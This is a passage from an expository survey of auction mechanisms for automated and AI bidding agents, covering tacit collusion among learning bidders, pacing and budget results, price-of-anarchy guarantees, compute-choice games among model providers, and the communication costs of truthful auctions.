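| First-price, side payments | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

The agents need a way to pay each other outside the auction, and each payment depends on what the other agent bid. Keeping bids secret would not always prevent such payments, because in a second-price auction with two bidders, the winner pays the loser's bid and so learns what it was.

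### Two refineries that learned to bid nothing

Agents can also bring prices down without paying each other. Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries that need pollution permits. Each day the operator sold 15,000 permits in five second-price auctions of 3,000 each. The refineries bid through Q-learners, reinforcement-learning programs that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The agents saw only how many permits each refinery held.

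Ng and colleagues compared three reward functions against a simple rule under which each refinery always bids the immediate profit it could make from the next batch.

| What the agents maximize | Average price per permit | Refineries' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate profit (no learning) | about $750 | $8.4 million |
| Own profit | about $100 | about $18 million |
| Joint profit | $0 | $19.5 million |
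| Own profit minus the rival's | about $550 | not reported |

When Ng and colleagues rewarded both agents for joint profit, the agents learned, without exchanging messages, to let each other win for nothing. That reward built in the collusive goal, so the agents only had to learn how to achieve it. The result in the second row is perhaps more worrying, because the price still fell by almost seven-eighths when each agent was rewarded only for its own refinery's profit.

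Part of that fall has an innocent explanation. A second-price auction is truthful for one batch on its own, but the permits a refinery wins in the first batch change what it would pay for the next. An agent that plans ahead may therefore do better by bidding less than the immediate profit. Ng and colleagues used only one random seed, so another run might settle at a different price.

Efficiency hardly changed. The operator's revenue and the refineries' profits add up to about $19.5 million in each of the first three rows, and total emissions are capped in every case. Collusion mainly moved about $11 million a day from the operator to the refineries. An operator that wanted only a good allocation could accept this, but a permit price of zero would be useless to one that relied on the price to decide whether the cap was too tight.

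### Budgets that last many rounds

The guarantees for no-regret learners apply to agents that can bid what they like in every round. But many users set a daily budget or require a minimum return on their spending. Their agents commonly use pacing, which multiplies every value by the same factor to set the bid and adjusts the factor over time. With a factor of 0.6, an agent bids 6 for a job worth 10. This factor plays the same role as 1/(1 + λ) in the vehicle auction's formula for bidders with budgets.

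In October 2026, Yang, Kumar and Kroer proved in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that no efficient method of setting these factors can guarantee every bidder low regret in repeated second-price auctions while keeping all of them within their limits. Regret here is how far a bidder falls short of the best set of items it could have won within its budget, given the others' bids. The result also covers bidders with return targets and holds even if a platform coordinates everyone's factors.

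The proof goes from unstable bidding to regret, and from there to a problem that is hard to compute:

1. A bidder whose factor keeps swinging wastes money. It overpays when the factor is high and misses bargains when it is low. Under suitable conditions, its regret therefore grows with the variance of its factor.
2. If every bidder has low regret, all the factors must be nearly constant.
3. Nearly constant factors that respect the budgets reveal an approximate equilibrium of the market.
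4. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

The theorem assumes that no efficient randomized algorithm exists for PPAD-hard problems. It also concerns the hardest markets, so many ordinary markets may still behave well.

But bidding can fail to settle with only three bidders. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, each item had one bidder who valued it at about 2/3 and another who valued it at about 1/3, with the pairs of bidders forming a circle. If bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 pays more and must bid less. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which raises bidder 1's costs and forces it to bid less. The pacing factors kept cycling under several common pacing algorithms, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even when longer runs used a smaller learning rate.

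A platform that supplies bidding agents cannot, in general, promise each customer a result close to the best that customer could have had, but it can watch for swings in the pacing factors as a warning sign. The theorem does not settle whether total welfare remains reasonable, though there are worst-case bounds on it even when individual bidders do badly.

### Payments chosen so that learning converges

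Another approach is to choose the payment and the learning algorithm together. Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026) do this for divisible resources in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*. Each agent requests an amount of every resource and proposes a price per unit. The operator grants the requests and charges each agent using a quadratic formula that depends on everyone's requests and prices.

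The operator chooses the coefficients of this formula by solving a set of matrix inequalities. The inequalities ensure that the game has exactly one equilibrium, that it maximizes welfare, that payments add up to zero there, and that no user would have done better by staying out. Because the only equilibrium maximizes welfare, the game has no bad equilibria like those that overbidding can create in a second-price auction.

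At the equilibrium, the charge to each agent for one more unit equals that unit's value to the system. For example, suppose two users share 10 units. The next unit is worth 12 − *x* to the first user, who already has *x* units, and 8 − *y* to the second, who has *y*. The best split is 7 and 3, because one more unit is then worth 5 to either user. At a charge of 5 per unit, each user asks for exactly its share. The formula's other terms return the money.

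Garjani and colleagues' mechanism can return all the money it collects, which VCG generally cannot, because it offers a weaker guarantee. Its payments make the right request an agent's best choice when the others are at equilibrium, but not necessarily otherwise, so the agents have to reach the equilibrium first. In each round, an agent estimates its average benefit from a sample of past experience, calculates its best response to aggregate information about the others, and moves part of the way towards it. Garjani and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance from the equilibrium goes to zero.

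The proof assumes that every agent follows this procedure. As in the experiment with two shippers, an agent that can predict how the others will adjust might gain by misleading them while they are still learning. Because the operator grants every request, total requests may also exceed the available capacity until the agents converge. Finally, each user's benefit must rise smoothly with the amount it receives, and by less for each additional unit. Bandwidth or electricity may meet this condition, but a job that needs a whole slot does not, because half a slot is worth nothing to it.

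## What user autonomy costs the system

In all the auctions described so far, the user's side chooses the bid. The operator could instead make that decision itself or give users even more freedom. Either change would alter how much private information affects the allocation and how much control the operator keeps.

Under central assignment, the operator picks the winners, so it controls the load exactly and users have no bids to manipulate. But the operator doesn't know what the jobs are worth. If it gives the two slots to two of the four cars at random, average welfare is 11.5, compared with a maximum of 17.

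Fixed priority classes rank jobs by something the operator can check. For example, motion planning might always go before image segmentation. If the 10-car and the 4-car have planning jobs, they get the slots and welfare is 14. The rule is predictable, and a rich user can't buy a place ahead of an ambulance. But the classes don't capture every difference in value, so the 4-car displaces the 7-car. Users also have a reason to mislabel their jobs if the operator can't inspect them.

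An auction with freely chosen bids lets private values affect the allocation, and welfare reaches 17 when the agents bid honestly. But the operator has to accept whatever strategies the agents adopt, including those in the overbidding equilibrium described earlier, in which the two low-value cars win and welfare falls to 6.

In the vehicle auction, users also choose when their agents bid and what goals the agents pursue. Suppose the 4-car and the 2-car can delay their jobs until a quiet round, each losing 0.2 in value. All four jobs then run, and welfare over the two rounds is 22.6. The operator could not have arranged this without knowing which jobs could wait. But it no longer decides when load arrives, and it can't assume that every agent maximizes value minus payment.

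### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy, the best possible welfare divided by that of the worst equilibrium, measures how much such freedom can reduce welfare. The bad four-car equilibrium gives a ratio of 17/6, or about 2.8. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) uses the inverse, the share of optimal welfare that the worst equilibrium achieves, which is 35% here.

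Second-price auctions have no general guarantee, because the same kind of overbidding can give a slot to a job worth almost nothing. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that nobody bids above their value. In a first-price auction, such a bid is costly because the winner has to pay it.

First-price auctions can still go wrong when bidders shade their bids, meaning that they bid below their values, by different amounts. Roughgarden and his coauthors give an example with two bidders and one item. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bidder bids half its value in equilibrium, and the higher value always wins. Now let the second bidder's value lie anywhere between 0 and 2. For a value *v*, the equilibrium bids become

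first bidder's bid = (4 / 3*v*) × (1 − √(1 − 3*v*²/4))

second bidder's bid = (4 / 3*v*) × (√(1 + 3*v*²/4) − 1)

The first bidder bids more aggressively because it faces a stronger rival. With a value of 0.8 it bids 0.46, while the second bidder bids only 0.43 with a value of 1. The first bidder wins the item, so welfare is 0.8 instead of 1. The second bidder doesn't bid more because it can't see when its rival's value is high, and with higher bids it would pay more in all the auctions it already wins.

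These formulas imply that the bidder with the lower value wins one auction in twelve. This mostly happens when the two values are close, so the equilibrium loses only about 2% of optimal welfare.

### A guarantee without finding the equilibrium

Most auctions with unequal bidders have no such formulas, but the smoothness argument gives a guarantee without them. Suppose one slot is for sale, the 10-car's job is the most valuable, and *p* is the winning bid in some equilibrium.

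1. The 10-car's agent could always bid 5. If that bid wins, the agent earns 5. If it loses, some rival bids at least 5, so *p* is at least 5. Either way, the agent earns at least 5 − *p*.
2. In equilibrium no change of bid pays, so the agent's actual utility is also at least 5 − *p*. The other agents earn at least 0, because they could bid 0.
3. Welfare is the agents' utility plus the operator's revenue *p*, so it is at least 5 − *p* + *p* = 5, half of the optimum.

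Replacing the bid of 5 with a suitable random bid raises the guaranteed share from 1/2 to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. More generally, an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if the bidders have alternative bids that satisfy

total utility from the alternative bids ≥ λ × optimal welfare − μ × revenue

whatever everyone currently bids. Each bidder's utility in this sum assumes that only that bidder switches. When μ is at least 1, every equilibrium keeps at least a share λ/μ of optimal welfare. The steps above used λ = 1/2 and μ = 1. An all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too, has the same two numbers and so keeps at least half.

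The argument also covers learners whose bids never settle. The alternative bid in step 1 is fixed at half of the agent's own value, whatever its rivals do. In the long run, a no-regret learner does at least as well as any fixed bid, so step 2 holds on average over many rounds. According to Roughgarden and colleagues, this remains true when agents see only the results of their own bids. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the argument to values that change every round.

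The guarantee applies to the values that agents act on, so it can fail for users' true values if users exaggerate to their own agents. It also does not cover revenue. The earlier pair of no-regret agents that matched each other's low bids cost the operator more than half of the competitive price without reducing welfare.

A stronger kind of learning prevents this. An agent has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing one of its bids with another every time it used that bid. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that average revenue then approaches the second-highest value. If bids between 0 and 1 move in steps of 1/*k*, the shortfall is at most 3/*k* plus an error that shrinks with time. Reducing this error to ε takes on the order of *k*⁵/ε² rounds. For *k* = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 320 million rounds, ignoring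 constants and logarithmic factors. The paper's simulated agents converged faster than this bound.

### Several items at once

Syrgkanis and Tardos showed in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) that the 63% guarantee also holds when an operator runs many first-price auctions at once, provided that users' values are fractionally subadditive. Under this condition, each user has one or more lists of item prices, and the value of any set of items is the highest total that any list gives for it. For example, a user with one job worth 10 that can run on either of two servers has two lists. One assigns 10 to the first server and 0 to the second, and the other does the reverse, so both servers together are still worth 10. The condition excludes a job that needs two servers at once and is worth nothing on one.

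If the operator sells the items one after another to users who each want only one, the guarantee falls from 63% to about 32%. Christodoulou and colleagues proved in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) that the 63% guarantee for simultaneous auctions cannot be improved, even when all users know one another's values.

Losses of this kind can come from poor coordination alone. Suppose two cars each have a job worth 1, and each can bid for only one of two servers. A central operator would send one car to each server, for a total welfare of 2. In one equilibrium, both cars pick a server at random and then bid a random amount below 1/2. Half the time they pick the same server and leave the other idle, so average welfare is 1.5. As the number of cars and servers grows equally, the share of servers in use falls towards 63%.

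For a single item, the guarantee improves if the bidders' values are independent. Jin and Lu proved in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022) that every equilibrium then keeps at least about 86.5% of optimal welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Cars that all need more help in heavy rain don't have independent values. The proof also covers only equilibria, and for no-regret learners the argument above guarantees only 63%.

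### Less freedom can cost more

Restricting users does not always help the system. When users bid separately on each item in simultaneous first-price auctions and know one another's values, every equilibrium without random bids is fully efficient. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) shows that when each user may choose only a single pacing factor for all of its bids, some auctions have no equilibrium without random bids, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general. Any such equilibrium achieves at least 63% of optimal welfare, but in the worst case even the best one achieves no more than that.

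A small case with two servers shows the instability. One user values servers X and Y at 10 and 6. Another values only Y, at 7. If the second user bids almost nothing, the first raises its factor slightly and takes both servers. The second outbids it on Y. The first can respond only by raising its price for X as well, and once Y costs 2.25 it does better to drop its factor to 0 and keep X for free. The second user then lowers its bid too, and the cycle starts again. (A different restriction, one number per user for a divisible resource, can cost up to 25% of welfare.)

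### AI agents that bid for prompts

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether markets among AI agents are likely to come close to the worst case. In the paper's model, agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value for the prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus its computing cost. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers and collects the reward.

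The guarantee improves if there is a "competitive floor". Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average top value. Their competition keeps the winning bid, and therefore welfare, at or above that floor. The usual 63% applies to the welfare above it, which gives

guaranteed share = 1 − 1/*e* + α/*e*

At α = 0.5, the guarantee is 82%. It is weaker if the floor sometimes fails, but more competitors make up for some of the loss. For example, if two agents reach 90% of the average top value in at least 90% of cases, the guarantee stays at 63%. With four such agents it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

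Trivedi and colleagues also relaxed the independence condition. Agents' values tend to be correlated because some prompts are hard for every model. The 86.5% guarantee still holds approximately if the values are nearly independent once bidders know the kind of prompt.

The researchers simulated an auction among 110 language models, using recorded answers to more than 30,000 prompts. They divided the prompts into 20 groups and compared the auction with central rules.

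| Rule | Share of optimal welfare | Share in the rule's worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Best single model for all prompts | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, deliberately bad equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

Choosing one model per group resembles a system of fixed priority classes. The auction does better because each bidder has an estimate of its own value for the particular prompt, while the central rule uses only the group. A central router with the same estimates would reach 100%, so the ten-point gap is the value of the bidders' extra information.

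These results suggest that typical losses are far below the worst case. For the same market, the competitive-floor formula guaranteed only 79.9% of welfare. The loss also depends on which models compete. A market with one strong general model and three weak or specialized ones lost 5.1% of welfare in a bad equilibrium, and replacing one of the three with a second general model cut the loss to 0.8%. An operator can also add competition by entering its own model at its announced value, which works like a minimum price.

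The simulated bidders knew how their rivals' values were distributed, and a solver calculated their strategies in advance. Agents that have to learn in a live market may do worse, at least while they are learning.

### When users have budgets

Budget limits can invalidate any guarantee about ordinary welfare. Suppose two cars bid for one slot in a first-price auction. The first car's job is worth 10, but its user can spend at most 5. The second car's job is worth 7, and its user can spend 7. The second car wins with a bid just above 5, so welfare is 7 instead of 10. If the first car's job were worth 1,000, the second car would still win and welfare would still be 7.

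Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, therefore use liquid welfare, which caps each user's value at its budget:

liquid welfare = sum over users of the smaller of value received and budget

By this measure, giving the slot to the 10-car is worth 5 and giving it to the 7-car is worth 7, so the auction picked the best outcome. The guarantees cover both equilibria and the long-run behaviour of no-regret learners.

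| Auction | Optimum / worst case | Guaranteed share of liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous first-price | 2.188 | 46% |
| Simultaneous second-price, no overbidding | 2 | 50% |
| Identical units at one common price, no overbidding | 2.188 | 46% |
| Simultaneous all-pay | 3 | 33% |

The budgets in these results have to hold only on average. An agent with an average budget of 5 could bid above 7 in some rounds and stay out of others. The first vehicle simulations capped every bid, which leaves a poor user with fewer options.

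Liquid welfare is the most that users could be made to pay for an allocation, so it is a sensible measure for an advertising platform but a questionable one for a public road. The 7-car's win would still maximize liquid welfare even if the 10-car were taking a patient to hospital.

Ordinary welfare has a milder form of the same problem, since it measures values in money. A rich user may pay 10 to avoid a short delay, while a poor user can justify paying only 7 for a job that matters much more to them. An auction that keeps 99% of welfare then gives the slot to the rich user. An operator that cares about need could reserve some capacity for fixed priority classes and auction the rest.

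### When agents pursue value instead of profit

Many advertisers tell their agents to win as much value as possible while keeping total spending within a set fraction of the value won. In second-price auctions, such a return target can halve welfare.

Suppose a fleet has a job worth 10 for server X, where nobody else bids, and a job worth 1 for server Y. Another user has a job worth 10 for Y. Each user's agent maximizes the total value of the jobs it wins but must not pay more than that total. The fleet's agent multiplies its values by 20, bidding 200 for X and 20 for Y, while the other agent bids 10 for Y. The fleet gets X for free and Y for 10, so it stays within its limit by paying 10 for jobs worth 11. The other agent would have to pay 20 to win Y, which would exceed its limit because its job is worth only 10.

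Welfare is 11 instead of 20. As the value of the fleet's second job approaches zero, the share of the optimal welfare achieved approaches one half, the worst possible result for any number of bidders and items. A profit-maximizing agent would never pay 10 for a job worth 1, but this agent does because its bargain on X lets it spend more and still meet its target, and it has no other use for the money.

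An operator that wants to steer the agents towards a better equilibrium must first calculate one. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that this is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find an equilibrium whose welfare is within any fixed factor below 2 of the best one. It is even hard to tell whether a market has an equilibrium that achieves noticeably more than half of optimal welfare. The proof uses markets in which some equilibrium is easy to find, so the difficulty comes from requiring high welfare.

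Finding a good path is also hard when learners never reach equilibrium but raise their bids after a long period of unspent surplus, with a threshold of about 1.23 instead of 2. Like the bounds, these results concern worst-case markets, so an operator may still be able to improve an ordinary one.

In first-price auctions, the loss depends on which goals users choose. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, describe an agent's goal as

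value − σ × payment

An agent maximizes profit when σ = 1 and value when σ = 0. Every agent also has a return target. The guaranteed share of liquid welfare is 63% if everyone maximizes profit and 50% if everyone maximizes value. If some users choose profit and others choose value, it falls to 46%, which is lower than if the operator could impose either goal on everyone. These guarantees also hold for no-regret learners.

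A good minimum price recovers much of the loss. If values add up across items, each item's minimum price is at least half of its top value, and all items sell, the guarantee rises to 82% for profit maximizers and 67% for value maximizers. The operator needs reasonable predictions of users' values to set such prices, because a minimum above the top value would leave the item unsold.

### Providers that choose how much to compute

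Freedom over how much of a resource to use can make a system less efficient even when nobody bids. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that sell access to language models. A provider can often improve an answer by using more computation, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best. Users pay for this computation, and providers earn more when they use more of it.

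In their introductory example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and providers charge 25% more than their costs. The first provider has two options:

| Computation | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

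The only competitor's best offer would leave the user with a gain of $0.38, so the user stays with the first provider whichever option that provider picks. The provider picks the high level, which raises its profit by $0.19 but lowers welfare by $0.35. The resulting price of anarchy is about 1.44.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then simulated markets for answering school-level maths problems. With nine providers of small models that don't reason step by step by default, the price of anarchy was 1.19, a welfare loss of 16%. With three providers of small reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%.

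As a remedy, they propose an auction in which each provider offers a quality and a price. The provider with the largest difference between the value of its quality and its price wins, and it receives the value of its quality minus the net value of the second-best offer. As in a second-price auction, the winner's own price doesn't affect what it receives, so each provider does best by choosing the level of computation that maximizes welfare and offering to work at cost. In the example above, the first provider would choose the low level and welfare would be $1.15. But the user would pay $0.90 and gain $0.50, slightly less than before, because the competitor is weak.

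Users did better in the simulations. In the market with nine providers, the winner generated two answers per problem, and the auction raised users' gain by 29% and welfare by 25%. Welfare rose by more than would be expected from the market's price of anarchy because the auction also sent every problem to the best provider, whereas users in the ordinary market sometimes chose worse ones. Providers' profits fell by 28% in the nine-provider market but tripled in the one with reasoning models.

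The simulations assume that all users value accuracy equally, but one user may want a quick draft and another a careful answer to the same question. A platform that treats them alike could choose the wrong amount of computation for both. The auction also depends on reliable quality estimates, which are easier to obtain for maths problems and code than for open-ended writing.

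## How much agents must tell the operator

The operator of the four-car auction needs only one number from each car, because the slots are identical and no car needs more than one slot. Agents that want combinations of different items have much more to report. Under VCG with *m* items, each agent must report a value for every bundle, or set of items, which comes to 2^*m* − 1 numbers. That is 3 numbers for two items, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

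To sell a single item, the operator needs less than one full number per agent. *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2022) describes an auction in which the operator repeatedly runs a small second-price auction among a random sample of bidders and announces the resulting price. The other bidders answer with one bit, staying in or dropping out. Bidders still lose nothing by bidding honestly. When there are very many bidders, the average bidder sends only slightly more than one bit, compared with perhaps 32 or 64 for a sealed bid.

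### Why the best allocation reveals prices

No such shortcut exists for bundles in general. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal supporting prices. At these prices, each user likes its own bundle at least as much as any other, and the operator could not collect more from a different allocation. This is true even if every agent is honest.

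An example with one slot shows why. Suppose the 10-car's agent has said that its value is at least 8, and the 7-car's agent that its value is at most 8. The operator can safely give the slot to the 10-car, and 8 is a supporting price. If the messages had allowed the 10-car's value to be 7.5 and the 7-car's to be 7.8, the operator could not have been sure which car should get the slot. Any messages that settle the winner for certain therefore identify a number between the two values.

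When two users divide *m* items, the operator has to rule out every other division, and each alternative needs its own prices. In the hardest cases, all divisions are equally good because whatever one user gains from a change, the other loses. This leaves no range of possible prices between the two users' values, so the price of each bundle has to match a user's value exactly. Different values therefore need different messages, and the agents must send at least as much information as one user's complete list of values.

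Accepting a good allocation instead of the best one does not much reduce how much users must communicate. With two users, the operator can guarantee half of optimal welfare by selling everything as one bundle to the higher bidder. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing more than half requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. For some distributions of values, even achieving more than half on average requires exponentially many bits.

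These are worst cases, and some kinds of values are much easier to communicate. If items are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a user want less of another, one price per item is enough. The agents can find these prices with polynomial communication, which grows only as a fixed power of *m*. If values are only submodular, meaning that each extra item is worth less than the one before, exact efficiency again needs exponential communication. With identical items, finding the exact optimum takes about as many numbers as there are items, but coming within any fixed percentage of it takes only on the order of log *m* bits.

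### One number for a share of the resource

Bandwidth and computing time can often be divided into shares of any size, so a full VCG bid would be a curve giving the agent's value for every possible share. The Kelly mechanism replaces the curve with a single number, the amount of money the agent will pay. The operator divides the resource in proportion to these payments, so an agent that pays 3 when the others pay 9 in total gets a quarter of it.

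If every agent treats the price per unit as fixed, the result is efficient. But a large user's agent will learn that its own bid raises the price. In the worst case, one user values the whole resource at *d* and each of a very large number of others values it at *d*/2, with smaller shares worth proportionally less.

1. If the first agent bids *w* and the others bid *s* in total, it earns *dw*/(*w* + *s*) − *w*.
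2. Its best bid satisfies *ds*/(*w* + *s*)² = 1. Because *s*/(*w* + *s*) is the share that goes to the others, this is the same as *d* × (1 − own share) = total bids.
3. The same condition holds for each small user, with *d*/2 in place of *d*. A small user's share is almost zero, so total bids must equal *d*/2.
4. Putting *d*/2 into the first agent's condition gives 1 − own share = 1/2.

The first user gets half the resource, which is worth *d*/2 to them. The others share the rest, which is worth *d*/4 to them in total. Welfare is therefore 3*d*/4, whereas giving the first user everything would yield *d*.

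With *d* = 10, the first agent bids 2.5 and earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. It could raise its share to 60% by bidding 3.75, but it would then earn only 2.25, because it would also pay the higher price for the half it already had.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the loss never exceeds 25%, as Yang and Hajek (2007) recount in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*. In a network of several links, this guarantee requires users to bid on each link separately. Johari and Tsitsiklis also showed, in *Efficiency of scalar-parameterized mechanisms* (2009), that no other one-number mechanism that sets the same price for everyone has a smaller worst-case loss.

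### Different prices for different users

An operator can do better with the same single number if it may charge agents different prices per unit. In a VCG–Kelly mechanism, each agent sends a number *w*, and the operator acts as if the agent's value for *x* units were *w* × log *x*, or *w* times some other curve that flattens as *x* grows. It then applies the VCG rule to these stand-in values.

Consider again the two users who share 10 units, where the next unit is worth 12 − *x* to the first and 8 − *y* to the second, and the best split is 7 and 3. With natural logarithms, the efficient equilibrium is:

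| User | Number sent | Units received | Value of the next unit | Payment | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 7 | 5 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Second | 15 | 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

The stand-in values are wrong at almost every quantity, but they give the correct value of the next unit. Each agent raises its number until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to that agent. That cost is the stand-in value the other agent would lose, which is 15/3 = 5 for the first agent and 35/7 = 5 for the second. The shares are still proportional to the numbers sent, as in the single-resource mechanisms that Yang and Hajek (2006) study in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*.

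Efficiency here depends on enough competition. With only these two users, there is also an equilibrium in which the first sends 100 and the second sends 0. The first gets all 10 units for free, and the second would have to pay about 10 per unit to get any, which is more than its first unit is worth to it. Welfare is then 70 instead of 79. Yang and Hajek rule this out by assuming that every link has at least two users who want only that link and would pay any price for a tiny first share of it. An operator without such users can add two artificial bidders with very small demands.

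VCG–Kelly also loses the main advantage of VCG, which is that an honest bid is best whatever the other agents do. The first agent's best number is 35 only because the second sends 15. Agents tell the operator less than in VCG, but they need to learn more about one another to choose their bids.

### Learning to bid for a share

Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, studied whether agents can learn to bid in a repeated Kelly mechanism. After each round, an agent needs to know only the total of the others' bids. An agent's value is *a* × log(share) plus a constant. This form fits a mobile operator that rents bandwidth and wants to divide it fairly among its *a* customers.

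The game has exactly one equilibrium. Ben Mazziane and colleagues proved that bids converge to it if all agents follow the same one of three rules:

- **Best response:** bid what would have been best against the others' last bids.
- **Gradient descent:** move the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised the last payoff.
- **Dual averaging:** set the bid from the sum of all such directions so far.

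Each proof has conditions on the learning step size or the minimum bid. Two best-response agents with *a* = 100 that both start at 25 would next bid about 39, 46 and 49, converging to 50.

In simulations of up to 3,000 rounds, best response came very close to equilibrium within 6 to 15 rounds. Gradient descent with a fixed step size took 117 to 252 rounds. One version of dual averaging, with shrinking steps, had not come as close when the simulations ended, although its average payoffs were similar.

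Mixed populations behaved differently. When nine agents used best response and one used either of the other rules, that one agent kept swinging between high and low bids, and its payoff repeatedly fell sharply. On a scale from 0 to 1, average payoffs stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 in every mixture, close to the equilibrium value of 0.655.

All the agents in the mixed simulations valued the resource equally, so an equal split was both the equilibrium and the best allocation. The results are therefore weak evidence about mixed learners whose users have different needs. Reaching equilibrium also doesn't remove the Kelly mechanism's own inefficiency, because large users still hold back their bids.

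### The extra bits that truthfulness costs

VCG is truthful, but it requires finding the best allocation, which can take exponential communication. An operator that settles for a good allocation needs a different truthful payment rule, which limits the allocations it can choose.

*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2018) explains the limit in terms of price menus. Every truthful auction works as if the operator showed each agent a menu with a price for every bundle, then gave the agent its most profitable bundle. The menu depends only on the other agents' values. In the four-car auction, the 7-car's menu has one entry, a slot at a price of 4, and that price would change with different rivals.

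Dobzinski proved that an auction that is truthful for all possible values and uses *b* bits of communication can have at most 2^*b* menus, or price lists, for any one agent. Suppose prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10. One item then has 11 possible menus, which take about 3.5 bits to distinguish. For 30 items, 104 bits are enough if each item has its own price and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. If every bundle can have its own price, it takes about 3.7 billion bits to distinguish the menus. A truthful auction with little communication is therefore limited to a small set of price lists, even when none of them fits the users well.

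Conversely, the communication an auction needs is at most polynomial in the number of bits needed to identify a menu, work out a price on it and break ties between equally profitable bundles. Breaking ties can take exponential communication even when there are very few menus, as in an auction Dobzinski constructed.

The table compares what operators can guarantee with polynomial communication, ignoring constant factors where *m* appears. Values are subadditive if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. The figures come from *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) and *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025).

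| Users' values | Share of optimal welfare if agents are honest anyway | Best known truthful auction without randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1/√*m* | (log *m*)/*m* |
| Subadditive | 50% | √((log *m*)/*m*) |
| Fractionally subadditive | 63% | √((log *m*)/*m*) |
| Gross substitutes | 100% | 100% |

The gaps in the middle rows are very large, but there may be better truthful auctions that researchers have not found. The proven gaps are much smaller. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) considers three users who each have either subadditive values or a value for only one particular bundle. In this setting, a truthful auction without randomness needs exponential communication to guarantee 36.6% of optimal welfare, while honest agents can reach 50% with polynomial communication. Qiu and colleagues showed that this proof does not extend to large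 numbers of users, because even honest agents can then guarantee only a third.

### Truthful against whom?

The gross-substitutes row leaves out a problem that matters for learning agents. "Truthful" in this literature usually means that honesty is best as long as the other agents act consistently with some set of values. Dominant-strategy truthfulness is stricter and requires that honesty be best even if the others act at random or out of spite.

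The two definitions differ when agents exchange messages over several steps. Suppose the 7-car's agent must first say whether its value is above or below 5. A rival could decide to bid high if it hears "above" and drop out if it hears "below". The 7-car's agent would then do better to lie. A rival honestly reporting a fixed value would not behave this way, so the weaker definition doesn't cover this case. But a learning agent might behave this way by accident, or because it had worked before.

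Making agents commit to their bids before they see anyone else's can help prevent manipulation, but an auction saves communication by basing later questions on earlier answers. Qiu proved in October 2026 that, for gross substitutes, no deterministic dominant-strategy auction with polynomial communication can guarantee a fixed share of optimal welfare. As the number of items *m* grows, the guaranteed share must shrink at least as fast as ((log *m*)/*m*)^(1/7), ignoring constants. This expression falls slowly and is still about one half for 1,000 items, so the theorem matters more for very large auctions than for ordinary ones.

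Randomness can recover some of the loss. For two users with submodular values, Qiu found a dominant-strategy auction that guarantees about 62% of the maximum total value with polynomial communication. The auction gives away some items at random. For each remaining item, both agents report how much that item alone would add to what they already hold. The agent that reports more may buy the item at the other's reported value. Each agent then buys the set it prefers from the items available to it at these prices. Before this result, nobody knew whether a truthful auction with polynomial communication could beat 50% for such users.

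### Bids that contain a plan

An agent's long list of values for different sets of resources often has a short explanation. A delivery firm's value for a set of trucks and mechanics, for example, follows from what it could deliver with them. In *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, Dolgov and Durfee (2006) let agents submit this explanation as their bid. Each agent sends a Markov decision process, a planning problem that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, their rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. The agent also states which resources each action requires.

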